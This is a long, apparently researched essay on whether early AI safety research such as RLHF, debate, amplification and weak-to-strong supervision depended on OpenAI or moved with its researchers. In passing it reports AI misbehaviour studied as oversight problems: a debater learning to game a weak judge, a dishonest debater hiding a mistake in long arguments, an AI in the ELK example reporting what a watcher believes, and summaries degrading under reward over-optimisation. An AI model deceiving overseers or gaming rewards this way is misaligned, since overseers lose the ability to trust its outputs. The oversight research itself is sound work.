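Only Amodei and Christiano co-wrote all four papers, and they also co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers on language models. They began collaborating before they were colleagues. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published a month after the preference paper (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*), Amodei said that *Concrete Problems* began when its six authors, who had each thought a little about AI accidents, decided to write their ideas down together.

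The two men also had ties outside work. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that both were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who ran it. As they were housemates and had already written a paper together, they didn't need OpenAI to introduce them.

OpenAI made the collaboration full-time. Amodei could have argued against synthetic feedback in his own time, but only an employer could give Christiano months to run the experiment and pay contractors to judge Atari games. Google Brain could have done this too, since Amodei already worked there and it could have hired Christiano when he finished his doctorate. DeepMind was less likely to bring them together, because both men would probably have had to move from California to London.

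We can't always tell from Amodei's name on a paper how much he contributed, because he managed the safety team, and managers in machine learning are often listed as authors on their teams' papers. Christiano's recollection confirms that Amodei influenced the 2017 experiment, and Irving credits Christiano with a large part in the origin of debate. There is little evidence of Amodei's part in debate and amplification beyond the author lists.

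Irving and Olah were also at Google Brain when Amodei was, and both followed him to OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and another of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the company's employees had worked together before, at Google Brain, OpenAI, universities or startups. OpenAI was one of several places where this group of friends and colleagues worked together, and the group had begun to form without it.

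### A safety team of two

OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano. A third person, almost certainly Irving, was due to join within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined a year earlier because OpenAI had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current work on AI.

Most of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI thought the long-term risks worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. Some changed their minds after seeing the preference paper. Others told him that it was ordinary machine learning and that they couldn't see what it had to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He and Christiano would then try to write another paper that made the connection clearer. Amodei and Olah had also had to win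 people over at Google Brain in 2016, so Amodei faced the same task at both employers.

The company also built tools that Amodei hoped to use, including Universe, software that let a program play thousands of browser games by looking at the screen. Amodei wanted to train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and study how it went wrong, which would have directly tested distributional shift. But the many copies of the learning program running in parallel fell out of sync, which made training difficult. By July 2017 OpenAI was moving to a different design. Universe had supplied the CoastRunners boat example, but it never became the large test of safety that Amodei had wanted.

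The best evidence that DeepMind could have replaced OpenAI at this point comes from Amodei. He told Wiblin that the two laboratories' views of AI, their research and their focus on safety were "actually pretty similar". The main difference he named was that OpenAI wanted to stay smaller and hire more selectively. He was trying to recruit listeners, so he had good reason to mention any larger advantage he saw.

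Amodei's kind of safety research was also easy to move to another employer. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine learning research. A company could see a use for a system that follows instructions better without sharing his worries about AGI.

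### DeepMind and Google Brain

DeepMind had far more money. It spent about $442 million in 2017, while OpenAI spent roughly $30 million, including $7.9 million on cloud computing.

DeepMind also had Legg, a co-founder who had long given talks about the risks of AGI. Ngo, who joined its safety team in 2018, describes the team in *What just happened?*. Legg had recently set up that team and another, the AGI team, which some staff called the "danger team". Both took AGI more seriously than the rest of the company, and both struggled to hire. The safety team mainly recruited people without a traditional background in machine learning, and the AGI team attracted engineers but few research scientists. Christiano would have had Legg as an ally and Leike as a colleague at DeepMind, but perhaps not many colleagues like Radford.

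The larger difference was what DeepMind's leaders thought would lead to AGI. The few who seriously planned for AGI mostly believed an AI needed some kind of body, at least in a simulation. For a time the AGI team was developing Gaia, a huge virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat one another. The team hoped the agents would become intelligent somewhat as animals had. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, thought text was of limited value because a system that only reads has no contact with the things words describe.

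DeepMind therefore paid little attention to GPT or GPT-2. As far as Ngo remembers, its only language work around 2018 and 2019 was in game-like worlds. He, Leike and Martic did some of this work in 2019, training virtual characters to follow written instructions by imitation and RLHF. DeepMind was thus combining language with human feedback, but the language was orders to a character, and people judged the character's movements. Christiano would probably have worked on this if he had gone there in 2017. It would have been a sensible next step after the Atari experiments, but would not have led directly to InstructGPT.

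Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be only about six years away, for reasons much like those behind Amodei's confidence in larger models. Ngo thinks almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic. Ngo was unhappy in his job there and says he was very unproductive, which may have affected his memory. But Mallaby gives much the same account, and DeepMind started work on its first large language model only in 2020, after Irving arrived.

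Staff at DeepMind also had less freedom to talk about why they did this research. In a comment on Ngo's essay, someone who worked in the company's communications and policy group from 2018 says the group advised researchers who were asked about AI and human extinction to call such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction, and to add that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Relaxing this rule took months of internal lobbying, with resistance coming from middle managers rather than the top. The rule did not stop technical work, since Leike published his plan for recursive reward modelling in 2018. It would have hindered Christiano's blog more than his experiments.

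Google Brain was a better substitute for the work on language. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, released the language models BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, and in January 2020 described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Jaques was also an intern there when she developed the penalty that OpenAI later used in RLHF.

Google Brain lacked a group that trained language models on human judgements. If Irving had stayed and Christiano had joined him, they could have started one. They would have had models at least as good as GPT-2 by late 2019. They might have had more trouble turning the results into a product, because Google didn't release Meena, but the experiments of 2019 and 2020 didn't need customers.

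### Universities, MIRI and Ought

Universities had studied learning from preferences for years before OpenAI took it up, but they lacked money. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016 to study how machines can learn what people want, started with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy over five years, or about $1.1 million a year for the whole centre. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury when Amodei was planning to use 10,000.

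Ten chips were enough for the Atari agents, the amplification experiment and the debates over handwritten digits. A university would have suited Christiano well until about 2018, particularly since he had most of his ideas at one. But it could not have given him a team of engineers or a language model that nobody else had yet released.

MIRI could give its researchers more freedom, but it wanted a different kind of research. According to Ngo, Nate Soares, then its director, explained in 2015 that MIRI looked for the parts of the problem that researchers couldn't solve even in a much easier version. This led MIRI towards mathematics and away from training neural networks. Christiano believed that AGI might well come from existing methods, and that researchers could start making such systems safe at once. Some people at MIRI thought this was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding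 of intelligence. MIRI later decided to keep most new results private by default to avoid speeding up AI. That policy would have ruled out the open publication that brought RLHF to other laboratories.

Ought was closer to Christiano's interests. This San Francisco nonprofit studied whether people can answer a hard question by splitting it among helpers who each see only a small part. In one experiment, programmers worked on a puzzle for ten minutes each and passed their notes to the next person. Such studies tested the assumption behind amplification that Christiano's 2018 experiment had not tested, and an independent group could run them because they needed no neural network. But to replace the helpers with AI, Ought had to wait for a company to supply a model, and it built its research assistant, Elicit, on GPT-3.

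| Employer, 2016 to 2020 | Computing | Language models | Colleagues for this work | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Modest in 2017, very large by 2020 | GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Radford | Open publication, but strong pull towards larger models |
| DeepMind | Very large | Little interest until 2020 | Leike, Legg and Martic | Open technical publication, tight control over talk of extinction |
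| Google Brain | Very large | BERT, T5 and Meena | Amodei to 2016, Irving to 2017, Olah to 2018 | Open publication of most research, little chance of a public chatbot |
| Universities | A few chips per student | Only those that companies released | Strong groups in preference learning at Berkeley and Texas | Wide, within a small budget |
| MIRI and Ought | Very little | None of their own | Few engineers | Widest, if the research fitted the group's aims |

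### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy, as well as OpenAI's founders, paid for OpenAI's safety research. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing its work on safety and governance.

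Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. It wanted to be close to companies that employed top researchers and were trying to build highly advanced AI, because it thought they would be essential for creating places to do technical safety research. It also hoped they would make the subject more respectable. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to clearly fit this description. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

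Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge of whether OpenAI and DeepMind were the best places for safety research. It chose the two companies largely based on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky was also engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed all these relationships. Its reasons may still have been good, but they add little evidence beyond what the researchers themselves believed.

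The grant was worth $10 million a year, about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth as much per year. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

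OpenAI could probably have managed without it. According to the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Altman's attitude at the time was roughly "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." This is one person's summary, but it is consistent with OpenAI having a billion dollars in pledges.

The grant matters more for what it could have paid for elsewhere. With $10 million a year, Amodei, Christiano and Irving could have set up an independent laboratory and run every experiment they published up to 2020, as long as they used other people's language models. In principle, the three-year total would even have covered the computing for GPT-3, at roughly $3.5 million. But the researchers would also have needed thousands of chips, staff who knew how to use them and money for failed attempts.

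These researchers had access to Open Philanthropy's money partly because they had joined OpenAI, and they might not have received as much elsewhere. Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI because it wanted influence over a company that might build AGI, and a small laboratory that only did safety research would not have offered that.

### Did OpenAI distort the research?

Hoffman thought that OpenAI's real gain from the grant was approval. By paying for a seat on the board, Open Philanthropy publicly showed that it took OpenAI seriously as a safety project. In 2026, Ngo made a similar complaint about the researchers in *What just happened?*, arguing that their presence gave OpenAI credibility and that working there drew them into making AI more capable.

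Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about making AI more capable would have produced much the same series of papers, from simulated backflips to InstructGPT. Christiano had argued for amplification partly on the grounds that an AI that imitates people should be safe, but the language model papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to study scalable oversight in a more principled way, and says neither got very far.

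He is right about the direction of the work, but OpenAI was not the main cause of it. Amodei had chosen to treat safety as a branch of machine learning before he joined OpenAI, and *Concrete Problems* is the result. In 2017 he told Wiblin that the preference research might turn out to be mostly ordinary machine learning with no bearing on the safety of AGI, and that he would be content with that. He also thought the research might speed up AI slightly. OpenAI gave him the means to take this approach much further than a university could have.

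The charge about credibility is stronger. Christiano had a reputation for careful thought and had made several good predictions about AI, and Ngo thinks people took this as a point in favour of OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He admits he did no better when he worked at OpenAI. He once voted down a forum post that criticised the safety community's closeness to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. People rarely volunteer such things about themselves, so his admission is good evidence that the pressure was real.

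GPT-2 is the clearest example. Mallaby lists Christiano with Amodei and Irving as someone who favoured scaling it up aggressively, but Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support this. The author lists fit Christiano's account, since Amodei signed the GPT-2 paper and Christiano did not. The GPT-3 paper thanks both Christiano and Irving for early discussions of scaling language models, but people can discuss a plan without supporting it. If Christiano did object, readers of his blog had no way of knowing. They saw one of the most respected people in the field working at a company building larger and larger models, and could reasonably have assumed that he approved.

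His later writing also suggests that he didn't oppose all scaling. He has argued that investing more in language models early slows progress later, when AI is more dangerous, because fewer easy improvements remain. That argument supports starting early, though he may have thought differently about GPT-2 at the time.

Marks, the head of scalable oversight at Anthropic, defended the order of Christiano's work. He argued that researchers have to study simple methods first, or they won't understand the complicated ones. If debate appeared to work but there was no ordinary RLHF to compare it with, nobody could tell whether the improvement came from the arguments between the two AI systems or only from the human judgements used in training. Irving's experiment with handwritten digits had a gap of this kind.

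Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a researcher who proposes a fix for some future failure of RLHF will convince few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail.

Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he would rather see researchers investigate whatever surprises them, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. That may be a good way to do science, but it doesn't answer Marks's example, because any claim that debate improves on RLHF needs a comparison with RLHF. The better objection to Marks is that his argument justifies the experiments of 2017, 2019 and 2020, which established what the simple method could do, but does much less to justify moving part of the team to production, as OpenAI did after the 2020 paper. Researchers can use a method as a baseline without turning it into a product.

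The 2020 paper also reported a result that someone interested only in better summaries might not have looked for. As Stiennon and colleagues trained models harder against the same reward model, the predicted scores kept rising, but after a certain point people liked the summaries less. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who has seldom spoken well of OpenAI, had praised the team for expecting this failure and measuring it. Ngo called this "a surprising and useful datapoint" and said it moved him slightly towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

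Another AI company would probably not have protected the researchers from these pressures. Ngo describes the same mixture of safety research and product development at DeepMind and Anthropic, and DeepMind had stricter rules about what its staff could say. Independent groups avoided much of this but had other problems as a result. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, commented on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 his colleagues had seen several easy ways to make language models more capable but chose not to pursue them or write about them. He thinks doing so would probably have made them richer and better known. Instead, they had trouble keeping staff and finding money, and nobody gives a group credit for work it decides not to do.

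## Did the research follow the researchers when they moved?

Some of the research followed them, but much of it also continued at OpenAI. Irving, Amodei and Leike were each soon doing similar work at a new employer, while OpenAI went on developing RLHF without them. Debate came closest to moving entirely with its inventor, Irving. OpenAI published little more on it after 2020, while he was still proving theorems about it in 2026.

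| Move | What the researcher continued | What the old employer continued | What lapsed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, OpenAI to DeepMind, about 2019 | RLHF on language models, debate | RLHF on language models, debates between people | Debate, after 2020 |
| Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021 | Large language models, RLHF, interpretability | Large language models, RLHF | Interpretability, for about two years |
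| Christiano, OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, 2021 | Theory of how to supervise a more knowledgeable AI | RLHF, and AI help for human judges | Most work under the name of amplification |
| Leike, DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021 | Recursive reward modelling | RLHF, under Irving | Little |
| Irving, DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | Debate theory | Debate theory and experiments | Little |
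| Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Supervision of strong models by weak ones | RLHF, and AI critics | The team he had led |

### Irving at DeepMind

DeepMind began work on its first large language model in 2020, after Irving arrived, and described it in December 2021. The model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Irving is listed last among the paper's more than 70 authors, where machine learning papers usually list a senior leader.

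In March 2022, Jacob Menick, Irving and colleagues described GopherCite, a version of Gopher they had trained with RLHF to support its answers with quotations from web pages. People judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions to be both plausible and properly supported.

Sparrow followed in September 2022. Amelia Glaese, Irving and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would be useful without breaking any of 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. They asked people to pick the best of several replies and, in separate conversations, to try to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule. They trained one reward model on the choices and another to predict whether a reply broke a rule, then used both to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with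 the model it started from.

Irving was less impressed by how well this good behaviour carried over to other tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that the Sparrow team added poetry to a model that mostly answered factual questions. The model still avoided racism when answering questions, but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

Within about three years of leaving OpenAI, Irving had helped build the same combination of a very large language model and human feedback at another company. This suggests that he didn't need OpenAI in particular, though he did need an employer that could pay for a model the size of Gopher. He also arrived knowing that RLHF had worked on GPT-2, and OpenAI had published InstructGPT by the time Sparrow appeared.

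### Debate theory in government

Irving, too, continued his research on debate after leaving OpenAI. At DeepMind he worked on the 2023 theory that limits how much computing an honest debater needs, and he kept researching debate at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

The problem he most wanted to solve came from OpenAI. Barnes's experiments there had shown that a dishonest debater could win with a long argument whose mistake neither side could find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find it:

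1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves on to that claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

If Alice's argument has 100 steps and one hidden mistake, Bob no longer has to name the wrong step. He can give every step a 99% probability of being correct. Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computing than Alice uses.

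But Bob can give the same answer when all 100 steps are correct. An argument is called unstable if it fails when each step is slightly doubtful, and the protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Alice wins only if she can find a stable argument, such as one with several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. The rule errs on the side of safety, but it might exclude a lot of mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof.

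The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three co-authors at Berkeley and the University of Texas found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026. Two other co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so by then the theory was no longer the work of a single employer's researchers.

The same partnership between AISI and Google DeepMind produced a result about how little a judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation that a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates can perform. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to read which gate Bob means, then three more to check that gate's output against its two inputs:

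$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a circuit of about a million gates, that comes to 23 bits. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. Real debaters may fail to find it, and prover-estimator debate was meant to reduce that problem.

Others are now extending the theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol in the line of prover-estimator debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the usual assumption that an AI can solve whole classes of very hard problems. An AI that seems to solve them has more likely learned something about the particular cases that arise in the world.

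Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to California. Two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him in founding Resolution, whose research areas include scalable oversight. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced $160 million for Resolution in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant is the funder's largest ever for AI safety and more than five times what it gave OpenAI in 2017. Resolution says that $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

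The grant shows that a funder will now back a researcher without a company behind him, but it doesn't show that one would have done so in 2017. When Resolution explained why good theorists should want to join, it mentioned Irving's part in establishing RLHF "at OpenAI and DeepMind", so the companies had helped to make the reputation that later let him work without them.

### Debate without any of the five

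Other groups have tested debate without employing any of the five. At New York University, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people hard questions about stories they had little time to read. Showing them arguments for a right and a wrong answer didn't make them more accurate, and neither did adding a round of replies.

Julian Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, had better results in 2023. Their debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could see only the quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after what researchers call consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debaters and judges were all people, so the experiment was close to what Barnes had done at OpenAI three years earlier.

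Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), most of them outside the large companies, then used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But two of the senior co-authors worked at Anthropic, where Amodei was chief executive, so New York University is the cleaner test.

Google DeepMind also continued to study debate after Irving left. Seven months later, in July 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues published tests of debate on reading, mathematics, coding and other tasks. Debate consistently beat consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but it didn't always beat a judge who answered alone.

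More recent results are similarly mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), adding a critic improved a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five tests on programming and puzzles, and had no effect in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title. Each human participant saw only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence them.

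*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in training, with an AI judge supplying the reward. When the judge was weak, letting the first debater reply to its critic helped the judge stay accurate for longer. But the debater also learned to use bold type and capital letters and to accuse its opponent. With a stronger judge, the extra reply made no difference.

Their work shows that once the idea of debate was public, researchers could run experiments on it without Irving or OpenAI. It doesn't show that somebody else would have invented debate, because all these researchers had access to the 2018 proposal. Universities ran the experiments four or five years after that proposal, when language models could read and argue reasonably well. The models' arguments are still short. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges,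 and that he still had no good solution to the problem Barnes had found.

### Anthropic's first assistants

The departure of Amodei and his colleagues was a larger test, because a whole group left at once. They started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. That December, Amanda Askell and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which compared several ways of teaching language models what people want, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Models that learned from rankings of better and worse answers did much better than models that only imitated good ones, and the gap often grew with model size.

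Four months later, Yuntao Bai and colleagues described the full procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). Workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then trained the reward model to score lower. The researchers put updated models into these conversations about once a week so that workers were judging recent behaviour. RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but slightly improved the largest ones.

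The Anthropic paper came out five weeks after the InstructGPT paper. The two companies had reached nearly the same point at nearly the same time, but their work was hardly independent. Tom Brown, who had worked on the Atari experiments in 2017, co-wrote the Anthropic paper, as did Amodei and Olah. Askell co-wrote both papers, and the InstructGPT paper lists her contribution as work she had done at OpenAI.

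The researchers took their skill with them. Anthropic's founders rebuilt in about 15 months something that OpenAI had developed over four years, though they already knew which approach worked. By 2021, Amodei and his colleagues no longer needed OpenAI, but they did need a company very like it, with its own large models and $124 million from investors in its first funding round.

### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

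Amodei, Olah and Christiano left OpenAI within a few weeks of each other, but the company's work on RLHF hardly paused. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* helps explain why. Some of Christiano's team had begun turning the 2020 results into a product before he left, and Lowe's production group became a separate team. InstructGPT appeared about a year later. Christiano is listed as an author, but the company finished the project without him. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

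The best evidence for crediting the institution is that by 2021 OpenAI had the code, the labellers, the customers and enough people who knew the method. It also had a commercial reason to continue the research, which it had lacked when Irving started the team in 2018.

Work without an obvious product did less well. The debates between people ended, and Barnes later joined Christiano at the Alignment Research Center. Interpretability research mostly stopped when Olah's group broke up, but OpenAI resumed it in 2023 with other researchers. A company can therefore restart a line of work after the researchers who started it leave, if it still wants the results.

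OpenAI now funds some theoretical research elsewhere. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AISI team that Irving had worked with. The company said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano didn't continue his RLHF work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded in 2021. His first large project there was a report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

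Christiano and his co-authors imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know about the theft, because it worked out what would happen in the room, but a person watching the video sees only a diamond. The researchers wanted to train the AI to tell people what it knows.

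People can reward only answers that look right to them. An AI trained this way might learn to report what it knows, or to say whatever a person watching the video would believe. Both habits earn the same reward on every question that people can check, so ordinary training doesn't favor one over the other. ARC invited outsiders to suggest solutions, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in prizes, but still considered the problem unsolved.

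Christiano had turned to amplification because of this same concern about what to do when the overseer knows less than the AI. The research needed no language model and almost no computing, so he could have done it at a university. He took the question with him to ARC, while the method that had needed engineers and large models stayed at OpenAI.

### Leike's two moves

Leike brought recursive reward modelling to OpenAI from DeepMind, where he had proposed it in 2018. In August 2022 he, Schulman and Jeff Wu published OpenAI's approach to alignment research, which relied mainly on this method for tasks too hard for people to judge.

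Leike's new team could test parts of his plan on much better language models. In June 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write criticisms of summaries. People who read these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. This was a small version of the AI help that the plan depended on. Christiano's team had already begun similar work on summarising books, so Leike had earlier work to build on.

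In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Sutskever in charge of a new group, Superalignment, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. That December the group published an experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation, to test whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger system. Collin Burns and colleagues had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the answers to language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with some changes to the training it came close to GPT-3.5's level. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 this way.

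Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI broke up the group. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", and named weak-to-strong generalisation as one of his new team's subjects. Burns went to Anthropic too. In 2025 both men co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which trained models on labels the models had produced themselves instead of human labels.

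OpenAI also kept part of this work. In June 2024 it published CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code. The lead author, Nat McAleese, had worked with Irving on GopherCite at DeepMind. So OpenAI was hiring people with experience in this work from DeepMind while its own people were leaving for Anthropic.

### Five careers are weak evidence

A researcher who wants to continue a project chooses an employer that will support it, so we should expect the project to continue after the move even if it depends heavily on the employer. Leike, for example, went to a company with large models and an interest in his subject. If he had been sent to a randomly chosen university, his research on GPT-4 would have stopped.

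People also leave for reasons connected with the work. Irving suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI companies may have an "evaporative cooling effect", in which people who doubt that good behaviour will carry over to more capable models leave, while those who expect it to carry over stay. If so, the research that remains at a company will change even if the company does nothing to change it.

By the time of the later moves, OpenAI had also helped build the skills that its former staff took elsewhere. Nobody can separate what Anthropic's founders had learned by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 from what they added in Anthropic's first papers. This is slightly easier to do for Irving, because he was already an experienced engineer when he came to OpenAI from Google Brain.

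There was also no large AI company without one of the five to use as a comparison. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. The pattern could reflect the influence of a few researchers, since those were their subjects, or the commercial reasons all three companies had to work on human feedback. Comparing the companies doesn't settle which, because each employed at least one of the five for most of that period.

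Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave AI companies for governments, because the company they leave "would pick up the slack" to some degree. He made that move himself in 2024, so he would be inclined to think this. Work on debate continued at Google DeepMind, which supports his view, but it ended at OpenAI.

### When universities lose people or buildings

Economists have studied much larger groups of scientists, sometimes in cases where nobody chose to move. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 with the later destruction of university buildings by Allied bombing. How many scientists a department lost, and whether bombs damaged it, had little to do with the quality of its research.

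Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Departments recovered from the bombing by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing the most distinguished scientists did the most harm.

This suggests that people matter more than equipment and take longer to replace, but it applies only loosely to OpenAI. A physicist in 1950 could do useful work in a damaged building, while a researcher without access to GPT-3 could not run experiments on it. OpenAI could also hire from a growing, well-funded field, whereas German universities had lost their scientists to a dictatorship and then a war. Waldinger also measured what the universities lost, not what the scientists achieved elsewhere. Petra Moser,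 Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where the émigrés had worked, so their knowledge had apparently moved with them.

Waldinger's earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), found that scientists who remained in Germany didn't become less productive when they lost good colleagues from their own department. This counts against the idea that just being near Radford or Sutskever improved everybody's work at OpenAI. But those German departments had few of the large joint projects that are normal in machine learning.

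Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died early. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover, including among those at other institutions. A death is a better test than a change of job because it is rarely related to how the research is going.

Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied how the deaths of 452 scientists affected their fields. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Losing a leader may therefore redirect a field rather than just slow it down. If Christiano had never worked on AI, others might have come up with different ways to supervise it. But there were few such outsiders in 2017, whereas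 an established part of medicine has hundreds of laboratories.

### When scientists change universities

Computer science is closer to the case of the five. Samuel Way and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 early-career professors at 205 departments in the United States and Canada. They compared pairs of professors who had trained at similar places, and those hired by the more prestigious university went on to publish more. Among professors with similar jobs, where they had trained made no clear difference to how much they published.

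Sam Zhang and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation that favours the employer, based on 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. In fields where people work in groups, they argued, professors at elite universities publish more because they have more funded students and junior researchers, not because each person in the group does more. OpenAI contributed to the language model papers in the same way, by giving Christiano and Irving engineers who would have been hard to pay for at a university.

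Yan and Ni (2026) found much less change in a newer study, *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, which followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They projected each professor's output from the years before the move and compared the projection with actual output. The difference was about 3% on average and never more than about 5%, even for professors who had moved to more prestigious universities. Four years after a move, citations were about 11% below the projection. The clearest change was a rise of roughly two percentage points in the share of co-authors who were new.

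The projection could hide a real benefit, because professors often move when their careers are going unusually well, and such a run might have ended anyway. But Yan and Ni also compared movers with similar people in the same department who stayed, and the difference was close to zero.

Both studies can be right, because Way and colleagues looked at first jobs and Yan and Ni looked at later moves. A first job may shape a career in ways that later jobs don't. Christiano joined OpenAI straight from his doctorate, so Way and colleagues' 2019 study is the better guide to him. Irving and Amodei had already worked elsewhere, so theirs were later moves. Neither study helps much with language models, though, because no university in either sample had anything as exclusive as OpenAI's GPT-3. Both also count papers and citations, and those counts would be the same if Christiano had spent 2018 to 2020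 writing equally good papers about something else.

### When AI researchers join companies

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States with their employment records. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained more than six times as many patents. Their earnings rose by 63% compared with similar people who changed jobs within universities.

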